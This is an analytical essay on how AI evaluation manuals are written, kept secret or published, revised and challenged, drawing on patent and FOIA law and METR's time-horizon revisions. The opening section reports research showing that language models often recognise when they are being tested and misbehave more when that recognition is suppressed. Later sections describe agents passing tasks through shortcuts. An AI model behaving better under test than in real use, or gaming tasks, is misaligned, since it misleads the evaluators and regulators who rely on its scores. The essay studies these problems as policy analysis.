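An AI model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones may well do better.

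A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence that recognition affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed internal activity patterns that seemed to represent being in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The ordinary tests therefore probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. The suppression could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

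Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but a language model might acquire one without anyone intending it, for example if training rewards good behaviour in situations that all look like tests. The score is misleading in both cases, though a regulator would probably treat them differently.

To check whether a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, evaluators can run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder company names, and once with realistic details. If the model behaves worse in the realistic version, the standard score overstates how well it behaves. If its behavior doesn't change, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the realistic version fooled the model.

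### Reports written under the assessor's headings

Companies can also write their safety documents to fit an assessor's headings. METR's template for safety frameworks uses the EU Code's terms for a rigorous evaluation, so a company that fills it in will produce a document much like what the AI Office expects. Platforms seem to adapt their documents to their auditors too. After FTI failed X's report on content moderation for leaving out the grounds for users' complaints, X probably added them the following year.

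There is little evidence of how common this is in AI, or whether it makes the reports worse. Nobody appears to have compared developers' safety reports from before and after the Code to see what they added and dropped. Standard headings make it easier to spot a missing answer, but staff may focus on filling them in and leave out risks that don't fit under any of them.

### Compliance or a broken measure

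On one view, a regulator wants companies to write to a good manual. A legislature can't tell every company what to do in detail, so it needs somebody to write the details down and companies to study and follow them. The applicant who adds "non-transitory" gives up any claim to signals, which nobody could legally own anyway. If X did add the grounds for complaints, its readers got information they were entitled to.

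The opposing view rests on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A score is useful because it usually goes together with a property that is harder to observe, such as clean exhaust on the road or safe behaviour in use. Once companies try to improve the score itself, it can stop reflecting that property, as happened with European cars.

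Which view is right depends largely on whether the manual lists everything the regulator wants or only samples it. If the law requires six figures in a report, a company that supplies all six accurately has complied, whatever its motive. But a set of 100 hacking tasks is a sample from thousands of possible ones, and a developer that trains its model to refuse only those 100 changes the score but does little to change how the model responds to the rest.

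Evaluators can find out by checking whether gains persist on tasks and questions that the manual doesn't mention. They need a second set of tasks that measures the same property in other words and formats, and they need to run both sets before and after the company prepares. If M₁ and M₂ are the scores on the manual's tasks before and after, and U₁ and U₂ are the scores on the unmentioned ones, the share of the gain that carries over is

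(U₂ − U₁)/(M₂ − M₁)

Suppose a model's rate of safe answers rises from 30% to 60% on the manual's tasks. If it also rises from 28% to 55% on tasks the manual doesn't mention, 90% of the gain has carried over, and the company can fairly call this compliance. If it rises only from 28% to 34% on those tasks, 20% of the gain has carried over. Even that might be due to chance, since with 400 unmentioned tasks the margin of error on the six-point gain could be about six points.

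The same check works outside AI. A road test can check vehicle emissions, and a court can check a patent without having to defer to the examiners' guidance, although few patents reach court and those that do are unlikely to be typical. For a safety report, the assessor can ask staff questions that no heading covers. METR did something close to this when it considered both whether Anthropic was right that the risk was low and why.

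### Rules drafted from manuals

Rule-makers seldom write rules from scratch, and a manual already in use is a convenient source. In an unusually clear example from American patent law, the patent office's 1987 notice on animals instructed examiners to refuse any claim "directed to or including within its scope a human being". Congress later made this law in nearly the same words, barring patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism", first through annual spending laws from 2004 and then permanently in the America Invents Act of 2011. The office described the 2011 provision as codifying its existing policy.

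Courts may borrow in the same way. Maslar and Mehta report a view that the Federal Circuit adopted the machine-or-transformation test in 2008 largely because it matched the thinking of the patent office's appeal board.

In AI, the best candidate is the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an outline of what a developer should commit to before it builds more capable models. Much of the outline reappears in the Code:

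| Element | METR's outline (2023) | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level | Capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities |
| Testing | Evaluations that give early warning | Evaluations, with a safety margin |
| Safeguards | Protections needed to handle each level | Mitigations for each tier |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause until they improve | Don't proceed, or restrict or withdraw the model |

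The Code resembles METR's outline in structure but not in wording, and its drafters may have taken the idea from METR, from AI companies or from both. Anthropic had published its own policy of this kind a week before METR's outline, and many other developers had promised similar frameworks by the time the drafters began work.

The scientific terms that the Code shares with Paskov and colleagues' proposal are too ordinary to show copying. A shared arbitrary detail would be stronger evidence. For instance, if the Code's example of 20 business days for elicitation also appeared in an earlier evaluators' manual, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence.

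There is little evidence that lawmakers are copying AI evaluators' manuals, apart from the general shape of the safety framework. A better test may come after the AI Office's January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. If the Office then publishes its own requirements, anyone can compare them with the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

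## Whether manuals should be published

A company can tailor what it writes to an assessor's manual only if it has seen the manual, so an assessor who worries about gaming may want to keep it private. But a private manual can contain a mistake for years before anyone outside finds out. Since the 1970s, American courts have been deciding disputes over whether manuals can be kept private, mostly manuals for federal agents and inspectors. Many of their arguments also apply to AI testing.

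### The case for publication

Suppose a regulator can take a model off the market if the model solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The developer can't plan for that without knowing the threshold, the number of attempts and what counts as a solution, and the statute may not include any of these. If the manual determines what the law requires in practice, keeping it secret is close to keeping the law secret. In 1975 the US Supreme Court said the country's open-records law showed a "strong congressional aversion to 'secret (agency) law'", as quoted in the Department of Justice's guide to that law.

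Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Because Zhu and colleagues could examine how the benchmark graded an agent's answers, they showed that an agent passes some airline tasks by doing nothing.

Keeping manuals secret is also unfair to new companies, because the secrecy is rarely complete. A developer that has been assessed five times, or has hired a former assessor, will know roughly what the manual contains, while a newcomer has to guess.

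Readers of the results also need the manual, because they can't compare two institutes' scores for a model without knowing, for example, how many attempts each institute allowed the model.

### A memo that patent applicants could not see

The US patent office may divide an application that claims "independent and distinct" inventions, and the applicant must then file a further application for each invention it still wants to protect. For decades the office's public manual required examiners to show that handling the inventions together would be a serious burden, for example because they belonged to different search classes. In April 2007 the office sent examiners a memo that dropped this requirement. According to Boundy, who later petitioned against the memo, examiners could now paste in a standard list of five reasons, two of them unrelated to the legal test, without indicating which one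 applied.

The office kept the memo hidden for more than two and a half years. During that time it issued two revisions of the public manual, both of which still contained the old requirement. Applicants could see that examiners were dividing their applications but could not see the instruction behind this.

After the memo's web address leaked, Boundy phoned the office and pointed to the manual's foreword, which said that notices left out of a new edition "may be considered obsolete". An official conceded the facts but insisted the office would not reverse examiners who used the memo's wording. In 2013 the office removed the contradiction by deleting that sentence from the foreword.

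Boundy estimates the cost to inventors at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, assuming that other attorneys see as many needless divisions as he does. The sequence of events is better evidence, but it only partly supports publication. Nobody could challenge the memo while it was secret. The office kept it after it became public, and Boundy reports that most of the examiners he dealt with a decade later still skipped the required explanation.

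### The case for secrecy

Some instructions stop working when the people they concern can read them. A 2011 dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of the Department of Education's "trigger figures", which alerted it to possible mismanagement of federal funds. If the trigger were a 20% rise in spending, a dishonest recipient who knew the figure would stop at 19%. An honest recipient doesn't need to know it, because staff use it to decide where to look and it doesn't define what anyone may do. An AI regulator that inspects only some of a developer's records has the same reason to hide how it chooses them. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a pass mark, which a company needs in order to know what the law requires.

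The damage from leaked test items is easier to calculate. If a model would solve a share p of fresh tasks but has memorised the answers to a share f of the test, its expected score is

f + (1 − f)p

A model that can really solve 40% of the tasks will score 58% once 30% of the items have leaked. The evaluator can't make an item secret again, so somebody has to write new ones, which in a field like virology takes scarce experts' time.

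Publishing other details endangers people who have nothing to do with the test. A set of questions and correct answers about making a pathogen is close to a set of instructions. Anyone who reads a red team's record of successful attacks can repeat them until the developer fixes the weakness.

Assessors also have commercial reasons to keep their manuals private. A firm that sells evaluations may have spent years on its methods, and competitors could copy a published protocol for free. A protocol may also describe parts of a model that the developer revealed in confidence. If assessors had to publish such details, developers would probably show them less, and the tests would get worse.

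### How American law treats staff manuals

The Freedom of Information Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings*, requires federal agencies to make public, without waiting for a request, any staff manuals and instructions "that affect a member of the public". An agency can't rely on a manual against somebody unless it has indexed and published the manual or the person knew its terms in time. The patent office's memo is hard to reconcile with that rule. In *Cox v. United States Department of Justice* (1978), a federal appeals court held that the handbook for federal drug agents was a staff manual under the Act.

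The Act has nine exemptions. For 30 years the argument over manuals was mainly about Exemption 2, which covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency".

#### *Crooker* and *Milner*

In 1978 Michael Crooker asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms for *Surveillance of Premises, Vehicles and Persons* (1977), a manual it used to train new agents. The bureau refused, then released all of it except parts of pages 8 to 29. The contents page lists "Types of Observation Posts" at page 8, which gives some idea of what the bureau was protecting. Crooker sued without a lawyer, arguing that citizens have a significant interest in how federal agents spy on them. A judge read the manual in private and sided with the bureau. Crooker never disputed that the withheld passages would help people break the law and avoid detection.

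The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with the judge. Its decision in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981) let agencies withhold a manual if it was predominantly internal and releasing it would significantly risk helping people get around a law or regulation. The exemption's wording contains no such test. The court relied heavily on a 1966 House of Representatives report, which described manuals for government investigators and examiners as exempt. The Senate's report had given only examples like parking and sick leave.

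Agencies later used *Crooker* for much more than police work. In his 2011 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed cases in which courts had let them withhold the trigger figures, guidelines for processing Medicare claims, and guidelines for settling cases against commodity traders. A regulator could probably have withheld its protocol for testing AI models too.

Breyer was dissenting in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected *Crooker* by eight votes to one. Glen Milner lived near a naval base in Washington State and had asked for data and maps showing how far explosions there would reach. The Navy refused, and a lower court agreed that a terrorist could use the maps to find the best targets. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that "personnel" rules are rules about employment, such as hiring, discipline and pay, and don't include every document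 that helps employees do their jobs. She added that Congress had put a circumvention test into a different exemption in 1986, which would have been pointless if Exemption 2 already contained one.

Breyer replied that *Crooker* had worked well in practice because courts had still ordered disclosure where secrecy seemed unreasonable. He also thought the remaining exemptions would leave gaps. Kagan has the better argument about the text, and the majority left any gaps for Congress to fill. But Breyer's worry about gaps was reasonable for agencies whose manuals have little to do with enforcing the law.

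#### What agencies can still withhold

The exemption that Congress amended in 1986 is now the main protection for working manuals. It applies to records compiled for law enforcement purposes, and it covers techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. It also covers guidelines for them if disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(E)*, a guide to the court decisions up to the end of 2023, shows how far it reaches:

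- **Civil cases:** The exemption isn't limited to crime. A court let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withhold its methods of questioning, because companies could have used them to coach witnesses.
- **Well-known techniques:** Courts have refused to protect wiretaps and pretext phone calls, which everyone knows about. They often protect unknown details of a known technique, such as when agents use it.
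- **Proof of harm:** Some courts protect techniques automatically, while most look for a risk that disclosure would help people evade the law. The appeal court in Washington calls this a "relatively low bar".

A federal agency that tested AI models to enforce a statute could therefore probably withhold its test items, and perhaps some of its scoring method. CAISI would have a harder case because it has no AI statute to enforce against developers. It could cite Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Milner*, which reads "law enforcement purposes" to include preventing crime and maintaining security, but no other justice joined that opinion. Other exemptions cover properly classified documents and trade secrets that a company has given to the government.

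Private evaluators and auditors don't need an exemption, because the Act binds only federal agencies. Unless another law or a contract requires disclosure, a firm like EY or a non-profit like METR can decide how much of its manual to publish.

### What the European Commission can keep from a developer

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that receives preliminary findings against it may ask to see the file. Article 8(5) of the European Commission's implementing regulation excludes from this access the internal documents of the Commission, the Act's scientific panel and national authorities, among others. The regulation doesn't mention test protocols, but one that AI Office staff wrote for their own use would probably count as an internal document. Under the same paragraph, the Commission may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

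Only the Commission benefits from that exception. Suppose it finds that a model solved 62% of a set of hacking tasks and that the developer's own tests should have revealed this. If the developer disputes the result, the Commission will have to disclose enough of its protocol to defend the figure. But if the Commission had tried three protocols and only one gave a high score, Article 8(5) would give the developer no right to see the other two, although they might be the developer's best defence.

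Another paragraph may help the developer a little, since it grants access to every document mentioned in the findings, subject to redactions. It is unclear whether those documents would include an internal protocol. Article 8(5) does not prevent the Commission from publishing its methods voluntarily.

### What AI evaluators publish now

Most published AI test results come with very little of the manual. *Evaluation Cards* collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to run the test again. For most tests, those settings were only the token limit and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. None of the results for agent tests included the limits on the run. When a developer and an outsider both reported results for the same model on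 the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

Some of these settings may be in papers that the project's software didn't capture. Still, the case for secrecy can't explain a gap this large, because a token limit doesn't help anyone make a weapon or memorise an answer, and it has little value as a trade secret.

The missing settings also make disagreements hard to resolve. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark combinations had results from more than one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations used the same metric, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but readers can't tell without the settings.

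Canada's institute calls for far more openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES). It says evaluators should publish by default, and should at least explain the test's purpose, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflicts of interest. The method includes the rubric for human graders and the version and prompt of any LLM judge.

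The institute proposes that evaluators withhold hazardous data, attack methods that could help criminals, and some of the test items. It is unsure how many items to withhold, but thinks it may have to be a large share, because a developer can use published items to generate similar ones and train on those. Instead of publishing hazardous data, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. The institute also distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and from developers, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

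### A divided manual

The Canadian advice is mainly about reporting results, but the same distinction between readers could be used to divide the manual itself. American agencies already have to do something like this. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release any "reasonably segregable portion" and normally mark what it has deleted. When it cuts a passage from a staff manual that it publishes, it must also justify the cut in writing. An evaluation protocol could be divided like this:

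| Part of the manual | Who may read it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested, number of attempts, token budget, rubric, scoring rule and threshold | Everyone | Before the test |
| Exact wording of an LLM judge's instructions | Everyone | After the result |
| Ordinary test items and answers | The evaluator and outside reviewers | Everyone, once the evaluator retires them |
| Hazardous items and working attacks | Cleared reviewers, and the developer where it has to fix a weakness | Not published |

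The judge's instructions should be published later than the rubric. Readers need to see them eventually, because rewording them can change a result by ten points or more. But a developer that had them in advance could tune its model to one judge's quirks, for example by having it put a refusal before a harmful answer.

The Commission's implementing regulation contains a usable model for cleared reviewers. A developer under investigation can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who may read the file without redactions. They can't be the developer's employees or pass on what they read, and they must report going to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. The Commission may require them to read documents at its premises, and in exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them. Reviewers of a test would need similar terms.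 They would check that the private items measure what is stated in the public part and that the answers are right.

#### Proving that the private part did not change

Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator hadn't altered the private part. After a surprising score, an evaluator could replace 20 items with easier ones and report only the new result. A cryptographic commitment makes such a change detectable without revealing the items.

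It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, while changing one comma produces a completely different one. As long as the function is sound, nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint or make a second file that matches it. The evaluator would use it in three steps:

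1. Before the test, the evaluator adds a long random number to the private file, computes the fingerprint and publishes it with the date.
2. The evaluator runs the test and keeps the file and the random number.
3. A cleared reviewer receives both, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published fingerprint. If they match, the file hasn't changed since that date.

The random number prevents people from guessing what the private file contains. Without it, if the file contained only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible values and see which one matched.

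An evaluator can also publish a separate fingerprint for each item, so that reviewers can check a few without seeing the rest. If the evaluator has changed 10% of the items, reviewers who check 20 at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one changed item (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A manual can match its published fingerprint and still contain wrong answers. The evaluator may also not have used that file in the test, so reviewers would need to compare it with the test records. An evaluator could publish fingerprints of five manuals and later reveal only the one that gave a convenient result, much as a provider on Arena could test many model variants and publish the best. A public register with one commitment per evaluation would prevent that.

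#### Objections that remain

The divided manual gives developers fair notice of how testers will judge them, but doesn't reveal the questions. It also makes most methods comparable. Scores are harder to compare, because two evaluators with different private items can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the items unless they share some items.

Errors are harder to correct in private test items than in a public scoring rule, which anyone can criticise. Only a few reviewers can check private items for wrong answers, and they may share the item writers' blind spots. Publishing retired items would expose such mistakes, but only after the evaluator had used the items.

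Running the test may also leak the items. If testers reach a model through the developer's interface, every question passes through the developer's servers. The Commission can make a developer switch off its logs, but most evaluators have to rely on the developer's promise to do so. The Canadian advice suggests holding some items back and comparing scores on the two sets as a partial check. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 items at random, and a model gets 85% on the 100 that have been used and 60% on the 100 that no developer has seen. The margin of error on that 25-point gap is about 12 points, so the model has probably seen many of the used items.

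Even if no private items leak, a developer can still train for the published rubric and format, and this will raise its score if those items cover a narrow range.

Hazardous details can also be hard to identify. American courts sometimes accept that harmless-looking facts are dangerous when combined, and an evaluator could use the same argument to hide nearly anything. Requiring a written reason for each deletion, as US law does for staff manuals, would at least let critics dispute those reasons.

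The division doesn't much help a contractor whose product is its scoring method. A regulator could buy the right to publish the method, or refuse to base a decision on a method it can't publish. Refusing seems reasonable if the decision could take a model off the market, because the developer couldn't otherwise check the rule used to decide its case.

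## How a manual can be revised and challenged

Publishing a manual lets outsiders find its mistakes, but someone still has to correct them, and readers need to know which version was used for each result. A manual therefore needs version numbers, a dated log that gives the reason for each change, and a named owner who answers for it. Evaluators should also register their plan before a test, so that they can't pick a convenient method afterwards. Outsiders need a way to comment on drafts and to contest a rule or how an assessor applied it. Few AI manuals have all of these features, though most of the features exist somewhere.

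### METR's changes to its time horizons

METR has revised its best-known measurement in public and left an unusually full record. The measurement is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, which METR also estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR runs the model on tasks of known length and fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

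In January 2026, METR (2026) updated the method to version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and editing 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect. To see how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The margins of error overlap widely, and METR attributed most of the changes in its published figures to the new tasks and to chance.

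After METR changed its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. This apparent speedup in AI progress was largely due to the change in tasks.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had been penalising steep curves and so inflating the time horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) explained the error and then tried other methods that it considered just as reasonable. Using different curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of these results stayed within METR's very wide published margins of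 error.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the figures from both versions and has a dated list of updates. The list is thinner than the posts behind it. The March entry mentions "a regularization mistake" without giving its size, and up to May 2026 there is no entry at all for the move to version 1.1. A fuller log might look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason | Effect on published figures |
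|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | More tasks, some edited or removed; new software | Some tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and few were long | GPT-5 up 55%, one GPT-4 version down 57% |
| 3 March | No more penalty on steep curves | Modelling mistake | Recent models down by up to 20% |
| 8 May | Warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable | Too few long tasks | None listed |

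METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can challenge the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts by the people who timed the tasks for METR raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. METR's own rough correction for a different problem, noise in the task lengths, would lower the best models' figures by about 30%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation the blogger tried. But the blogger couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could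 also change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data, which it is free to withhold.

### Rescoring old results

Critics can fairly object that revising a manual breaks comparisons between results. For example, an older model might pass 40 of 100 tasks, ten of them by shortcuts such as looking up the answer, and a newer model might pass 52, fourteen by shortcuts. If the evaluator decides between the two tests that shortcuts no longer count, the newer model scores 38 against the older model's recorded 40, even though it did better under either rule.

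| Rule | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts count for both | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Shortcuts count for neither | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Rule changes between the tests | 40 | 38 | −2 |

The published record shows a fall, while either rule applied to both models shows a rise. The recorded change combines the newer model's gain under the new rule with the new rule's effect on the older model:

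(38 − 30) + (30 − 40) = 8 − 10 = −2

The evaluator can avoid the false impression by rescoring the older model and publishing both its original and revised scores. To do this, the evaluator needs good records. OMSF's *Standards and best practices*, a playbook for benchmarks, recommends keeping the input, the protocol and the output under version control before and after a change. A reviewer who has the transcripts of the old runs can find the ten shortcuts without running the model again. NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts, which would let outsiders check the rescoring.

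Rescoring can't show what the older model would have done if the shortcuts had been closed. It might have solved four of those ten tasks without them and scored 34, so its rescored 30 is a minimum. Finding out requires a new run, and the model may no longer exist. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. If an evaluator can neither rescore nor rerun a model, the honest course is to mark a break in the series. A rise of eight points on 100 tasks could also be due to chance.

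### Registering the plan

An evaluator can also change the method during a single test, after seeing the results. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at ten hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have crossed it when measured on METR's full set of tasks, but not when measured on only the private ones. METR considers both choices of tasks reasonable. Nothing suggests that it chose one to get a particular result, but a reader of another evaluator's report might have no way to tell whether that evaluator had.

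Registration means filing a dated plan before the test. The plan lists the tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget, the treatment of cheating and the method of analysis. Medical researchers register drug trials this way, but this doesn't seem to be routine in AI evaluation. METR does part of it by tuning its set-up on a small group of tasks before testing on a separate, larger group.

Evaluators cannot foresee every fault when they write a plan. METR, for example, sometimes has to repair tasks and restart runs partway through. If all changes were banned, evaluators would have to publish results they knew were wrong. They could instead label each departure from the plan and, where possible, publish the result under the original plan alongside the revised result.

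### The patent office's manual team

USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure (MPEP)*, a web page from 2008, describes a dedicated team that updated the patent examiners' manual, took suggestions from the public by post and email, and answered questions about what existing practices meant. The team, which reported to the Deputy Commissioner for Patent Examination Policy, also had to make sure that new policies reached staff through revisions of the manual or other official announcements.

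In 2008, though, examiners already had the hidden memo that contradicted the manual on dividing applications. *What Every Patent and Trademark Lawyer Should Understand About the MPEP* (Boundy, 2023) identifies the memo's author as John Love, who held the same post of Deputy Commissioner, so the official in charge of the manual had bypassed it.

Naming an owner for the manual helps little if staff also follow instructions in other documents. The patent office could have prevented this with a rule that no instruction to examiners takes effect until it appears in the manual's public log. The log would also have to cover software. Boundy complains of requirements that exist only on web pages about the filing system and change without notice, and the default settings in a testing toolkit can change in much the same way.

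### Comments on NIST's draft

The US government's main manual for automated AI tests, AI 800-2, is still a draft. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked what was missing or wrong, which practices were established and which were only emerging, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. NIST did not plan to publish the replies but warned that they might be subject to public disclosure.

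Some commenters published their own letters, including researchers at Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They say the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task is not reliable at it, because it would succeed in all of five independent runs only 17% of the time. This matters to a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised. NIST would have reason to seek other opinions, because the researchers were recommending measures from their own study of 14 models, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

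Civil rights groups asked NIST to expand the framework. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluation standards "define what gets measured".

By early December NIST appeared to have published neither a final version nor a list of changes, so outsiders can't tell which arguments it accepted. NIST was more open about AI 800-1, its draft on the misuse of AI models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second version through a public docket as well as by email. The AI Alliance, an industry group, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in that version. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the advocacy group's earlier advice, including more detail on timelines. Both groups were reporting their own success, and NIST might have made the changes anyway.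 A published reply to each main argument would show whether the comments led to the changes.

#### Who has time to comment

Comment periods favour organisations with staff to write letters. The Princeton letter goes through the draft practice by practice, and a small charity would hardly have the staff time to do that for every document that affects its members.

Answering a survey takes less effort. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) drew 43 audit requirements from published work and had 128 practitioners rate them. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable, and the practitioners also made 586 substantive comments. The researchers refined the requirements and added one, on components from outside suppliers, but dropped none. People may agree too easily with a sensible-looking list, and a survey of practitioners leaves out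 most of the people whom a faulty system would harm. A manual's owner could pay some representatives of those people to comment, and should in any case answer arguments on their merits rather than count how many people make them.

#### Whether consultation is too slow

AI is changing faster than NIST is revising its draft. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grew more than fourfold in the eight months after NIST stopped taking comments. But the comment period lasted only two of the draft's first ten months, so dropping it would have saved little time.

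People also use manuals that are still drafts. The international Network's July 2026 guide refers readers to NIST's draft AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents. If NIST later changes that advice, evaluators who followed it will need to know which draft they used.

Much of a manual ages slowly anyway. The advice against tuning a prompt on the items that count towards the score will hold for any model, while a suitable token budget may be out of date within months. An owner could keep such numbers in an annex and change them immediately when necessary, with each urgent change expiring after six months unless the owner has consulted on it and confirmed it. NIST seems in no hurry to shorten consultation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) allows 90 days for comments on a new draft, until 22 February 2027. (Uplift is the extra ability that people get from using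 AI.)

### Boundy's asymmetry

Some challenges concern whether a manual may impose a rule at all. Boundy calls American guidance "asymmetric". An agency head can order staff to follow a manual, and the public may rely on that order. But the manual can't add duties for the public, because Congress requires agencies to do that by regulation.

An applicant can therefore hold the patent office to three kinds of statement in its manual:

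- an instruction to staff, such as "the examiner must"
- a promise that the office will do something if the applicant does something first
- a reading of an ambiguous rule that favours the applicant

The manual's chapter on dividing applications requires examiners to justify a division more fully than the regulations do, and Boundy considers that requirement enforceable. But the office can't use the chapter to change the statute's "independent and distinct" inventions to "independent or distinct" ones, a change that would let examiners divide more applications.

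Boundy's best example is *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which concerned a federal regulation requiring zoo fences strong enough to contain the animals. The department had issued guidance that fences for tigers had to be eight feet high. An appeals court held that nobody could derive eight feet from the regulation by interpreting it, so the department couldn't enforce the number. Numbers in an evaluation protocol have the same weakness. If a US statute required "adequate" testing of AI models, an agency could order its own testers to allow five attempts at each task, but it would probably need a regulation to make developers do the same.

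Boundy still lists section 1207.04 of the manual as invalid, five years after Gilbert Hyatt lost his case against it. He also admits that the patent office often ignores the limits he describes, and that it is sometimes best for an applicant to "just roll over".

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which supported Parrillo's research, has tried to make objecting easier. In a 2017 recommendation on policy statements, a common kind of guidance, it advised agencies to give people a fair opportunity to argue for another lawful approach or for changing the guidance. It suggested letting them appeal to someone more senior if a front-line official refuses. It also suggested that agencies publish their decision and reasons when they accept an alternative that others could use. Publishing these would help reduce the suspicion of favouritism that, Parrillo found, makes agencies reluctant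 to grant exceptions. The recommendation is only advice, and Boundy has seen no sign that the patent office has followed the Conference's recommendations on guidance.

### Private auditors and voluntary tests

The asymmetry exists to restrain bodies that can compel people. Among private assessors, it best fits Europe's notified bodies, because most medical device makers need their certificates. A manufacturer that satisfies the notified bodies' shared questionnaire should be able to rely on it and to object if an assessor demands something the law doesn't require.

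Boundy's rule fits platform audits less well, because he says guidance binds an agency's staff only where nobody else loses by it, and a lenient audit usually harms someone. The problem in those audits was mostly that the criteria demanded too little. X, for example, defined proportionate enforcement as following its own policies. If X could rely on that definition against everyone, its users would lose a protection that the Digital Services Act gives them. A platform should be able to hold its auditor to the agreed criteria through their contract, but those criteria shouldn't bind the regulator. The European Commission took this view of audits when it refused to treat FTI's favourable conclusion on X as binding.

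A voluntary test creates no legal duty, and a developer that dislikes METR's treatment of cheating can decline to take part. It still makes sense for the manual to bind the evaluator's own staff. An evaluator should apply the rules it has announced, and a developer that gave access on that understanding can fairly complain if it doesn't. Their contract should therefore name the version of the protocol.

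Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory when someone other than its issuer requires it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observes that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. If every insurer required tests that follow AI 800-2, a company that needed insurance would have to comply. Boundy's asymmetry would give it no defence, because the insurers would have imposed the requirement, not NIST.

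### Contesting a result

A developer might argue that a shortcut in a hacking test should count because a real criminal would use it. This challenges the rule itself, so the manual's owner should decide it for every model at once. If the developer accepts the rule but denies that its model took a shortcut in a particular run, a reviewer can settle that from the transcript.

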